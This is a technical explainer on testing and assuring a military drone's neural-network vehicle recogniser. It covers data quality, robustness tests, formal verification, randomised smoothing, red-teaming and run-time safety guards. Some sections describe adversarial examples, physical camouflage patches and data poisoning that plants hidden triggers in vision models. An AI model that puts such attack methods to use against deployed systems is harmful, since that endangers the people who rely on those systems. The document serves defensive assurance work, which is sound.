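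The drone's 20 conditions might include netting at dusk, netting in an orchard and an orchard at dusk, but not netting in an orchard at dusk. Light, terrain and concealment have 80 three-way combinations, and 20 conditions can cover at most 20 of them. Covering all 80 takes at least 80 conditions, or 239,600 pictures.

NIST's evidence is also about conventional software, where a fault often sits in one branch of the code. A neural network's performance is more likely to decline gradually as difficulties add up. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, tested three road-vehicle detectors on photographs edited to add fog, darkness, rain and snow. They set a pass mark of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed vehicles and false alarms. When they varied one factor at a time, 5 of 15 cases included failing settings.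 When they varied two, 19 of 27 did, although many of those pairs may contain a factor that can cause failure alone. The results for medium fog with the strongest darkening are a better warning. The detector with the best score in clear conditions, 0.782, fell to 0.643 there and was the only one of the three to fail.

Li and colleagues also use earlier results to choose the next test. Their program estimates where passing turns into failing and picks the setting that should most reduce uncertainty about that boundary. With three factors, it needed to test about 69 of 729 settings on average, and 188 of 190 runs kept both kinds of wrong decision within 5 per cent. When they used one detector's boundary to predict another's, about a third of the decisions were wrong, so a retrained network may need a new search. Nobody yet knows whether boundaries found on edited pictures hold in natural weather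 on a new road.

For the drone, the team could start with the 20 pairwise conditions, then search more closely around any failures. It should still cover all 80 combinations of light, terrain and concealment, because the enemy can choose among them.

### Four properties of good data

The UK Ministry of Defence says data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, four tests it takes from a 2021 survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson. Eye-level pictures of museum tanks are not relevant to a drone. A collection taken mostly in summer is incomplete for winter flying. A balanced collection has enough examples of rare classes for the model to learn them, even if this makes them more common in the data than in reality. Accuracy applies to the bounding boxes and labels, and to the camera, which should have the same characteristics as the drone's.

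Balance can conflict with completeness, because completeness includes matching real-world proportions. If half the vehicles in the training pictures are military, the network has many examples of them to learn from. But if half the vehicles in the final test are also military, about 98 per cent of the invented recogniser's alerts will be correct, compared with 49 per cent when only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military. The team should therefore balance the training data but report final results for a realistic mix.

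EASA expects evidence that data follow the distribution stated for the domain. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, take the target distribution for each factor from real-world records if possible, then from simulation, then from a physical assumption, and only then from experts. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

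*D* = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*)

where *P* is the target share of each value and *Q* is its share of the data. Suppose the team expects 40 per cent of flights in bright sun, 40 in dull daylight, 15 at dusk and 5 by moonlight, but its pictures are split 70, 25, 4 and 1. Then *D* is about 0.24. Stefani and colleagues class 0.15 to 0.30 as moderate and recommend collecting more of what is missing, here every kind of light except bright sun. Their bands are rules of thumb and have no regulatory force. They reject the chi-squared test, a standard check that EASA suggests, for large data sets, where even a trivial mismatch can count as statistically significant.

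This works for light and weather, which have long records. But for concealment, the team has only an intelligence officer's estimate, which may be out of date within a week.

### Separation and records of origin

The ministry requires separate training, test and verification data, but engineers may misread these terms. In JSP 936, developers use "test data" to judge when they have trained the model enough, which most machine-learning engineers call validation data. A separate team uses "verification data" to check the model independently. A contract should define all three terms.

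Near-copies are the easiest way to spoil the separation between the three data sets. If developers shuffle frames from one flight among them, the final check will use almost the same pictures the network learned from. Developers should assign each whole flight to one set, and preferably do the same for each site and individual vehicle. The ministry wants verification data collected separately where possible, with examples inside the domain, at its edges and outside it.

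*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes how developers more than tripled an image data set by repositioning objects, rotating scenes and varying backgrounds and brightness until it matched the operating domain, then split it into three sets. Splitting the data after altering images is safe only if every altered copy stays in the same set as its original.

Teams must also record where data came from and what happened to them before the model used them. For the drone, this means recording the place, time, camera, flight, labeller, permissions and later edits for each picture. If a contractor spends a month labelling tractors as armoured vehicles, the team can use these records to find the affected pictures and every model trained on them, without rechecking all 200,000 pictures. The duty covers data from suppliers and from the ministry itself, partly because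 an enemy may have tampered with them.

### Scarce and secret data

Armies have few pictures of enemy vehicles, and many of those are secret. A model trained on classified data must carry at least the same classification, and combining many pictures may raise it. If the team trains on secret pictures, a drone that the enemy may shoot down would carry a secret model and be harder to lend to an ally. The team should measure how much the secret pictures improve the model before it decides to use them.

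Where data is scarce, the European Defence Agency suggests using synthetic data or methods that need less data. The main one of these methods is transfer learning, in which a model trained on plentiful civilian images learns a military task from a few examples.

At the Dutch research organisation TNO, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) combined the two in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*. They took a detector already trained on large civil collections, taught it 15 types of military vehicle, and tested it on 449 real photographs. Some of the synthetic pictures came from 3D models and others from an image generator that they had tuned on the same few real photographs. The scores below are out of 100 and are higher when the detector finds and names more vehicles with fewer false alarms. A box counts as correct if the area it shares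 with the true box is at least half the area the two cover together.

| Training pictures | 8 real per type | 24 real per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real and both kinds of synthetic | 79.1 | 88.4 |

The detector scored 26.6 with 2,250 simulated pictures and no real ones, but 62.9 with 120 real ones. Synthetic pictures were much more useful when added to real ones. When Fokkinga and colleagues also guided the image generator with outlines from 3D models, the detector scored 82.7 with eight real pictures per type and both kinds of synthetic picture. That almost matches its score with 24 real pictures per type alone, so adding the synthetic pictures helped about as much as adding 16 real ones per type.

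These results are probably optimistic for the drone. Most of the photographs were close-ups, in which vehicles are easy to locate, while the drone may have to find a truck 20 pixels long. The experiment used another 150 real pictures to choose the best version of each detector, so it needed more real data than the table shows.

Simulated and real pictures differ in texture, lighting, background and sensor noise, so a network trained on simulated ones may learn quirks of the simulation instead of features of the vehicle. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by TNO and the Swedish defence research agency FOI, suggests that a few real pictures may help correct this. It also reports that variety often helps more than realism. A team with a limited budget should therefore simulate more backgrounds and viewpoints before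 paying for more lifelike vehicles. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) is more cautious, citing a study in which training on pictures from the generator Stable Diffusion gave worse results than comparable training on real ones. It recommends supervision by machine-learning experts.

Synthetic pictures also help testers find weaknesses, because they can add mist to a scene and leave everything else unchanged. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that such tests are only as good as the simulation, so the final verification still needs real pictures.

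Small-data methods do little to reduce that need. Eight pictures may be enough to train a network to recognise a new vehicle, but if it then recognises all eight new examples in a test, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that its miss rate is below about 31 per cent. If it recognises all of 30 new examples, roughly the number per type in the Dutch test, the limit is still about 10 per cent. For a rare enemy vehicle, the army may have enough pictures to train the network long before it has enough to show that the training worked.

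## Testing robustness before deployment

The drone's team has an operating domain, a collection of pictures and a recogniser that may score well on them. It still needs to know how the recogniser performs when mist thickens during a flight or an enemy tries to defeat the camera. Engineers have four main ways to find out before deployment: tests under natural change, deliberate attacks, mathematical proof, and randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of a picture and takes the recogniser's most common classification. No single method is enough, because those with the strongest guarantees cover the smallest changes.

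### Tests under natural change

The cheapest way to test robustness is to alter pictures the team already has. A program adds blur, mist, darkness or sensor noise at several strengths, and the team counts how many vehicles the recogniser still finds at each strength.

Because every altered picture has an original, the comparison needs fewer pictures than two separate tests would. Suppose the fictional recogniser finds 950 of 1,000 vehicles in clear pictures. After the program adds mist, it misses 60 of those and finds 10 it had missed before, for a total of 900. The drop is 5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 1.6 points. Two unrelated sets of 1,000 pictures would give a margin of about 2.3 points, and the team would need roughly twice as many pictures to match the paired test.

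The result is most useful as a curve. If misses rise slowly as mist thickens and then jump, the team can set the drone's weather limit below the density where the jump occurs. The team also needs to test changes in combination, as Li and colleagues showed in their experiments with fog and darkness.

Adding mist to 1,000 pictures takes minutes, whereas photographing 1,000 vehicles in real mist could take a season. However, tests on edited pictures can overstate a network's robustness. Real mist obscures a distant truck more than a near one, while a crude editing program adds the same amount of mist to both. The developers may also have trained the network on pictures from the same program, in which case a good result mainly shows that the network has learned to handle that program's mist. The testers should therefore keep some kinds of edit secret from the developers and check a sample of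 the results against pictures taken in real weather.

Filters cannot produce new terrain, and a change of place can matter as much as bad weather. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that Andreea Postovan and Mădălina Eraşcu trained to read German road signs. The most accurate one recognised 96.5 per cent of German signs, but only 88.2 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese ones, even though the test left out sign types missing from the German collection. The three collections probably differ in cameras and picture quality too, so the country may not explain the whole drop, although an army that moves its drone abroad also changes several things at once.

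### Deliberate attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give the wrong answer. For an image, the alteration can be digital, changing the pixel values, or physical, changing the object in front of the camera.

Digital attacks are very effective in the laboratory. The competition included 45 queries about the three road-sign networks, using three pictures for each network and five limits on how much each pixel's brightness could change, from 1 to 15 levels out of 255. The winning tool found a change that altered the network's answer in 36 of the 45 cases, and no tool proved any of the other nine safe. The networks read between 82 and 96 per cent of German signs correctly, so measuring ordinary accuracy did not reveal the weakness.

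The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and add the successful attacks to the training data. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) called it the most successful defence of its kind. The paper also reported that stronger attackers had later broken many defences whose inventors had tested them but not proved them robust.

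An unsuccessful attack may mean that the network is robust or that the attacker did not look hard enough. In the competition, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, found 1,007 violations of the required properties, while the winner found 1,182. On one set of networks, which researchers had built with hidden weaknesses, the winner found 45 violations and SuperSimple found none. A basic search can therefore help reject a bad network, but finding no violations this way is a poor reason to accept one. Proper attack tests cost more because they need skilled people who understand the defence and can change their approach when an attack fails.

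Data poisoning happens during training. An attacker who can add or relabel training images may make the model less accurate, which ordinary tests should catch, or plant a hidden trigger, which is harder to find. Research since 2017 has shown that a road-sign model trained on poisoned data can read normal signs correctly but misread a stop sign that carries a particular sticker. The poisoned model passes standard tests because the test images don't include that sticker.

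Inspecting the data gives limited protection. Suppose an enemy has slipped 200 altered pictures into the drone's 200,000. Inspectors who check 1,500 at random have a 78 per cent chance of drawing at least one altered picture, and they need to check 2,995 to raise that to 95 per cent. They may then find it difficult to recognise the picture as altered if its label is correct. Records of origin give stronger protection, because they let the team retrain without one supplier's pictures and look for vehicles on which the original and retrained networks give different results. This finds a trigger only if some of the pictures used to compare the networks contain it.

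### Mathematical proof

A proof can settle what an attack leaves open. Its usual target is local robustness. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define it for a network *N*, an input *x* and a distance *ε* (they write *δ*):

*N*(*x*′) = *N*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖∞ ≤ *ε*

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single number in the input. If *ε* is two brightness levels, all pixels may change at the same time, each by up to two levels. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image then has 5 to the power of 10,000 permitted variants, too many to test.

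A verifier instead calculates with ranges. Take an invented network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, which computes

*h* = max(0, *a* − *b*), *k* = max(0, *a* + *b* − 0.6), score = *h* − *k* + 0.1

and reports a truck whenever the score is above zero. At *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2 the score is 0.3. To prove robustness within *ε* = 0.1, the verifier lets *a* range from 0.4 to 0.6 and *b* from 0.1 to 0.3. Then *h* lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and *k* between 0 and 0.3. The lowest possible score seems to be 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = −0.1, so the proof fails.

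The estimate is too pessimistic because it combines the lowest *h* with the highest *k*, and no single input produces both. The verifier can improve it by treating the two states of *k* separately. If *k* is zero, the score is at least 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If *k* is positive, the formula simplifies to 0.7 − 2*b*, which is at least 0.1. The score is positive in both cases, so the network is robust at this point.

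The best tools work much like this, but they use tighter ranges and run many cases at once on graphics processors. The number of cases is the difficulty, because each unit of the form max(0, …), known as a ReLU, can double it. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Tools avoid most of these by showing that many units cannot change state within the permitted range.

#### The collision-avoidance networks

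The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had a table that gave the right advice for each situation, but at more than two gigabytes it was too large for certified aircraft computers. They explored replacing it with 45 small neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Earlier simulations of 1.5 million encounters could not rule out a wrong answer between the simulated points.

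Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never output "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. They also found an input for which one network's output differed from the table's, a fault that the developers planned to remove by retraining. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers then learned that the behaviour was acceptable and the written requirement was wrong. In that case, the verifier was most useful as a check on the specification.

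The tool took about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 networks and timed out on the other four. Proof time rose steeply with the distance *ε*. At one test point, proving robustness took 6 seconds for *ε* = 0.01 and about four hours for *ε* = 0.1.

The tools have improved a lot since then. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, proving 139 and refuting 47, within a limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main contest. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 with no wrong answers. Its two developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

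#### Why images are harder

The five inputs of an ACAS Xu network have physical meanings, so engineers can describe a whole region of airspace by giving a range for each input. Pixel ranges cannot describe a set such as "all pictures of a truck under netting", so a proof about an image network usually covers only one picture and small variations of it, and each new picture needs its own proof.

Network size alone is no longer the main obstacle to verification. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries on an image classifier with 138 million weights, more than three times as many as the drone's recogniser has, but some of those queries allowed only a single pixel to change. Another set of queries, about a camera moving inside a room, allowed a shift of around 0.00001 metres, which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers in half a millionth of a second.

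Object detectors add another difficulty because they output a set of boxes, each with a position and a class. The competition included a simplified detector that took pictures of 52 by 52 pixels. Entrants had to prove that at least one box would still find the same object under small changes, and the winner did so in 66 of 72 cases. *LipSSD* (2026) describes a more relevant example from aviation, a runway detector trained and certified by its developers on aerial crops of 128 by 128 pixels. Certifying a drone's detector that searches a full frame for a truck 20 pixels long is still well beyond these results.

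Some researchers restore physical meaning to the inputs by placing an image generator in front of the network. One set of competition queries concerned a camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft. The generator produced the runway picture from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing the surroundings. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, proving 59 and refuting one. The drone's team could do the same with range and viewing angle, but the proof would hold only for the truck images the generator can produce.

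Networks that are easy to prove robust tend to be less accurate. One supplied by Konstantin Kaulen classified 83.5 per cent of small photographs correctly, and was provably correct on 66 per cent when each pixel could change by 2 levels in 255. A second network, trained for changes of 8 levels, classified 57.2 per cent correctly and was provably correct on 35.5 per cent. Across six such networks, 2,994 of 60,000 queries remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each. Those queries took nearly 35 days of computing in total.

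Verifiers are software and can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked valid evidence, although a late bug in one tool, Agate, accounted for most of these answers. A wrong claim of safety can also go unnoticed. On 200 queries about vision transformers, a type of neural network, one tool reported proofs for all 200 and the next best for 123. The larger number may be correct, but the contest was unlikely to expose an error because the organisers of that set had removed nearly every picture with a known counterexample. A team that relies on a proof should confirm it with a second, unrelated tool.

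It should also verify the compressed version that will fly and account for rounding, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. The competition had to write special rules for answers that depended on rounding.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. It makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original picture cannot change the vote counts much, because the noise is far larger than the change.

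Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how much change the vote can withstand. Let *σ* be the strength of the noise, *p*₁ a lower limit on the probability of the winning class and *p*₂ an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The answer stays the same for every change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With *σ* = 0.25, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, the two converted values are 2.33 and −2.33, so *R* is 0.125 × 4.65, or about 0.58.

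This distance, unlike the *ε* in the proofs, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. A radius of 0.58 allows one pixel to change by up to about 148 levels out of 255, 100 pixels by about 15 each, or 1,000 pixels by fewer than 5 each.

Larger radii reduce accuracy because they need stronger noise. The results below are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

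| Radius | Provably correct within the radius | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The vote is also slow. The method needs 688 noisy copies that all receive the same answer to show, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that the winning class has a probability of at least 0.99. If each copy took the 200 milliseconds that the drone's specification allows for a frame, a single certificate would take more than two minutes. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that the method usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per picture, and that some certificates, typically fewer than 0.1 per cent, may be false.

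The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, which is the network together with the noise and the vote. If the drone's computer is too slow to run the vote and the team deploys the plain network instead, the certificate does not cover that network.

#### Why pixel distance says little about camouflage

A truck 500 metres from the drone is 80 pixels long in the image and, if it is 30 pixels high, covers 2,400 pixels. Netting that changes each pixel by 50 brightness levels alters the image by (50/255) × √2,400, or about 9.6, which is more than 16 times the certified radius. At 2,000 metres the truck covers only 150 pixels, but the same netting still produces a change of 2.4, about four times the radius.

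Harmless changes can be just as large. A thin cloud that dims a million-pixel frame by two levels changes it by a pixel distance of 7.8, and an operator would barely notice. A slight dimming and a fully covered truck are therefore similar in pixel distance. No radius can correct this, because one large enough to include the netting would also include pictures in which the truck is gone.

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, try to certify robustness to more meaningful changes. For each picture, their method finds the 500 most similar ones in the training data and works out how they differ from one another. It then adds noise mainly along those differences, so the certified region extends further in the directions in which real pictures vary. In a test of detecting whether faces were smiling, the method had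 a certified accuracy of 92 per cent at a noise setting of 0.5, against 45 per cent for ordinary smoothing.

That comparison is less favourable than it looks. The new method multiplies the noise setting by the local variation in the data, so the same setting can produce very different amounts of noise in the two methods. The main results also come from only 100 test pictures. The more serious limit for the drone is that the method learns what counts as natural variation from pictures the team already has. If none of them shows the enemy's new netting, the certificate does not cover it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges a similar limit, that present certificates cannot cover every way of altering a picture.

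### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, has run two programmes on hostile inputs. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), ended in 2024. It paid for new defences, but its most lasting products are tools for testing them. These include Armory, a platform for running repeatable attacks against defences, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches designed to fool object detectors. The patches were photographed in public at different distances and angles and in different light. They often failed under those conditions, but some still made a detector report an object that was not there, occasionally even a detector the designers had no access to. The researchers could also flag many patches as odd-looking regions of the picture.

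The current programme is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month, four-stage effort to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack complete ground and air systems in realistic exercises. The first stage is four months of planning, according to AFCEA, a US association for military communications. The second lasts nine months and has four exercises, which measure the attackers' and defenders' initial performance.

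The test systems are a ground vehicle with colour cameras and a laser scanner, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) tells bidders that the red team will have to consider several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the target, so that DARPA can compare the effects. Both conditions are closer to war than most laboratory tests. For example, a pattern that hides a truck from a colour camera may not hide the heat of its engine from a thermal camera.

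SABER's main results are still to come. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests.

#### Do laboratory attacks matter?

Sceptics can cite DARPA's *SABER* page, which states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". Most demonstrations gave the researchers full control of the data and access to the model's internals, which an enemy seldom has. An enemy also has cheaper options, such as smoke or an ordinary net.

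In its white paper, the European Defence Agency treats deception of AI systems as a remote concern for now. It expects deception to continue indefinitely, because people will always think of something the trainers did not, but concludes that developers should first work on basic functions that nobody may yet be trying to attack. This is inconsistent with the paper's recommendation for research on detecting adversarial attacks during operation.

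DARPA instead concludes from the lack of demonstrations that the risk is largely unknown, because the Department of Defense has only a limited ability to assess its deployed systems for such weaknesses. An enemy with a working attack would also have good reason to keep it secret. The laboratory's main advantage, access to the model, may not last. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines with its model on board, the enemy may be able to study that model for as long as it likes.

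The sceptics are mostly right about digital attacks on the drone but wrong about physical deception. An enemy who can change individual pixels between the camera and the network already has access to the aircraft's computer and could delete the detection boxes instead. That is a matter for computer security, and small pixel changes are useful mainly as a stress test. But a recogniser meant to find hidden vehicles must cope with concealment to do its job, so the white paper's own order of priorities puts testing against physical deception near the top.

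Each programme has to design its own attacks for now, because outside help will be limited for a while. Sofia and colleagues propose setting up basic adversarial testing for defence in 2026 and 2027, and an open robustness benchmark only between 2027 and 2029.

### A test plan for the drone

The team should first freeze one version of the recogniser, with its weights already compressed, and write down the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Most of the budget should go on real flights and physical deception. The amounts below are invented but realistic.

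| Test | Amount | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Edited mist, blur, darkness and noise | 1,000 pictures, each with its original | No sudden rise in misses inside the weather limits |
| Flights over every combination of light, terrain and concealment | 30 vehicles for each of 80 combinations | At most two misses in any combination |
| Inspection of the training data | 2,995 random pictures | No unexplained change to a picture or label |
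| Attack by an independent red team | Three weeks, with increasing access | No cheap trick that works repeatedly |
| Proof of the range and map limits | All permitted inputs | No box outside the limits |

Meeting the pass mark for the flights, at most two misses in 30 vehicles, shows with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 20 per cent. A test of 14 vehicles with no misses would support the same claim, but a recogniser with a true miss rate of 5 per cent would fail it about half the time. The same recogniser passes the 30-vehicle test about 81 per cent of the time. The tests need 2,400 vehicles in total, which should come from many separate flights. If a combination fails, the team can repeat the test once with new vehicles, and should otherwise remove the combination from the operating domain or warn operators not to rely on the boxes for that combination.

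The red team should test the recogniser on real trucks, using nets, branches, paint and decoys. In the first week the team should know only what an enemy could observe from the ground. In the second it may see the recogniser's bounding boxes, and in the third it should have the model's weights, as if an enemy had captured a drone. The team should try to cause false alarms as well as misses, because an enemy might gain more from provoking an artillery strike on a bus than from hiding a tank. An operator should watch the original pictures throughout, since a painted pattern that fools the network may look absurd to a person.

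The team cannot turn the red team's results into a failure rate, because the formula that requires about 3/*p* trials assumes a random sample, while attackers look for the worst case. Sixty failed attempts show only that this group did not find a successful attack in three weeks. The report to the risk owner should therefore state who attacked, for how long and with what access.

Formal proof is worth the effort for the small program that withholds boxes beyond 2,000 metres or over a town, because it has so few inputs that a verifier can cover them all. To choose between two candidate networks for the recogniser, the team can measure local robustness on small crops or use smoothing on the ground, but neither result supports a claim about camouflage.

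The team should keep every picture and every trick that defeated the recogniser. When developers retrain it overnight, nobody will have time to repeat 80 sets of flights, but a computer can test the new version on the whole collection before morning.

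## Limiting the effects of errors during operation

The drone's recogniser can pass every test in its plan and still miss almost one vehicle in five under some conditions. More testing will not remove those errors, so the team needs run-time assurance to stop them from doing harm in flight. This means monitoring the system in operation and switching to a safe response when it leaves set limits. The European Defence Agency expects AI to shift effort towards run-time assurance, because engineers can establish less before deployment and so have to catch more afterwards. Thorough testing is still necessary, because run-time assurance cannot replace having some confidence in the main system, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) warn in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*.

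If a model is wrong once in 100 cases and a monitor catches 90 per cent of its errors, one error in 1,000 cases goes undetected (0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001). The 90 per cent must hold for this particular model's errors. If developers trained the model and the monitor on the same summer pictures, both may fail in snow, and the catch rate might fall to 50 per cent, leaving five undetected errors in 1,000 cases. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes more generally that duplicating learned components leaves a system vulnerable to faults they share, and that using different methods or sensors reduces the problem.

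Measuring the catch rate takes a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor catches at least 90 per cent of errors, the team needs a sample of 29 genuine errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If one case in 100 contains an error, the team would have to label about 2,900 cases to find that many. Artificial errors are quicker to produce but may be easier to catch.

### A simple guard around a complex controller

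Hobbs and colleagues introduce run-time assurance with a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. They use this example because the same arrangement could protect an aircraft from a neural network's errors. The system needs only the aircraft's path and the height of the terrain, so it works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying.

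The standard form of this arrangement is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. Suppose the army upgrades the fictional drone so that a neural network steers it to keep a flagged truck in view, and the drone must never fly over a nearby town. Simplex would work like this:

1. The network, which nobody has verified, proposes a steering command.
2. A monitor uses the drone's position, speed and heading to check whether a simple fallback could still keep it away from the town.
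3. If the answer is yes, a switch passes the network's command to the controls. If it is no, the switch hands control to the fallback.
4. The fallback, a short program that engineers can verify fully, turns the drone away at constant height.

The monitor must act before the drone breaks the rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable states, from which the fallback can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common switching rule that shrinks this set by the furthest the system could move before the next check.

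At 20 metres a second and a bank of 30 degrees, the drone turns in a circle with a radius of *v*²/(*g* tan 30°), or about 71 metres, so it needs that much room to turn away if it is flying straight at the boundary. The team might add 10 metres for the half-second between checks, 20 for the second it takes to roll into the turn and 10 for navigation error, so that the fallback takes control 111 metres from the town. But a wind of 10 metres a second blowing towards the town would add about 80 metres. If the designers left wind out of their model, the drone would cross the boundary even if the guard switched to the fallback when they intended.

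A wider margin protects against such mistakes but takes control from the network in places where it was flying safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the same trade-off in calculating the recoverable states, where a fixed approximation takes little computation to check but tends to be too cautious for complicated motion. The team also needs a separate threshold for returning control to the network, perhaps 250 metres, or the drone may switch repeatedly between the network and the fallback at the boundary.

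The standards body ASTM adapted this design for aircraft in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, whose active edition dates from 2021. The standard adds an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them, because the guard is useless if it has the wrong position for the aircraft. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain two of the ideas behind the standard. First, the guard must meet the assurance level that the protected function would otherwise have needed. If a steering error could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet the highest level, even though the network meets none. Second, the guard must cover every condition in which the network operates, with a monitor that can detect the problem and a fallback that can deal with it. Where either is missing, the designers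 must build it or forbid flight in those conditions.

The team can replace the network without verifying the guard again, which would help with overnight retraining. But the guard only protects against hazards that instruments can measure, such as being too close to a town, and not against trucks that the network misses.

### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

The most prominent military example is the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Since the late 1990s it has had a system of "safety trips". The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it began to fly machine-learning agents.

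| Date | In control | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 December 2022 | AI agents from two research programmes | 12 flights against simulated opponents |
| December 2022 to September 2023 | Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme | 21 flights, leading to dogfights with a crewed F-16 |
| September 2024 | A human pilot under a run-time assurance system | 14 tests in five flights |
| April 2026 | An AI agent using an infrared sensor | 27 interceptions in eight flights |

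The first two rows probably overlap. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the aircraft in the dogfights came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots never had to use their switch to disconnect the AI during these fights, but the automatic trips may still have acted. The 2026 figures come from *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (Lockheed Martin, 2026), a press release by the aircraft's developer.

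These flights are better evidence for the guard than for the agents. Even if all 21 flights in the second row had been free of serious failures, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 13 per cent per flight. The guard did allow the team to change flight-critical software rapidly. They made more than 100,000 lines of changes over those 21 flights, and the Air Force Research Laboratory says one group could fly an agent, update it and fly it again within hours. An uncrewed drone could not use the whole arrangement, because the last fallback on the X-62A was a person in the cockpit.

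A full switch to the fallback can be abrupt, so some systems blend the fallback's command with the original one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2024 tests of one such system, which gives the fallback a weight between 0 and 1 that rises as the aircraft nears a limit. The pilot tried to break through a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the system kept the aircraft between them. It let the aircraft exceed its g-limit by fractions of a g, because the controls respond slightly after the command. In these flights, the system supervised only a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related method with a neural network at the controls, but in simulation. According to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, in April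 2026 the school also tested enhanced safety rules that stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by their users.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The drone's recogniser needs another kind of monitor that estimates whether to rely on the network's answer for a given picture. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tried three types on a network that finds runways in images. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating domain. Another compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, detail and edges with the training data. The third looked for unusual patterns in the network's calculations.

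Without monitors, the network was wrong on about 20 per cent of images under a strict test of where it drew the box. With two monitors, errors still got through on 12.7 per cent. The availability cost, which measures how often monitors discard good results, was 27.5 per cent. Discarding images at random would also remove errors, roughly in proportion to the number discarded, so the reduction is small for the number of good results lost. The monitors were deliberately simple, and more advanced ones may work better.

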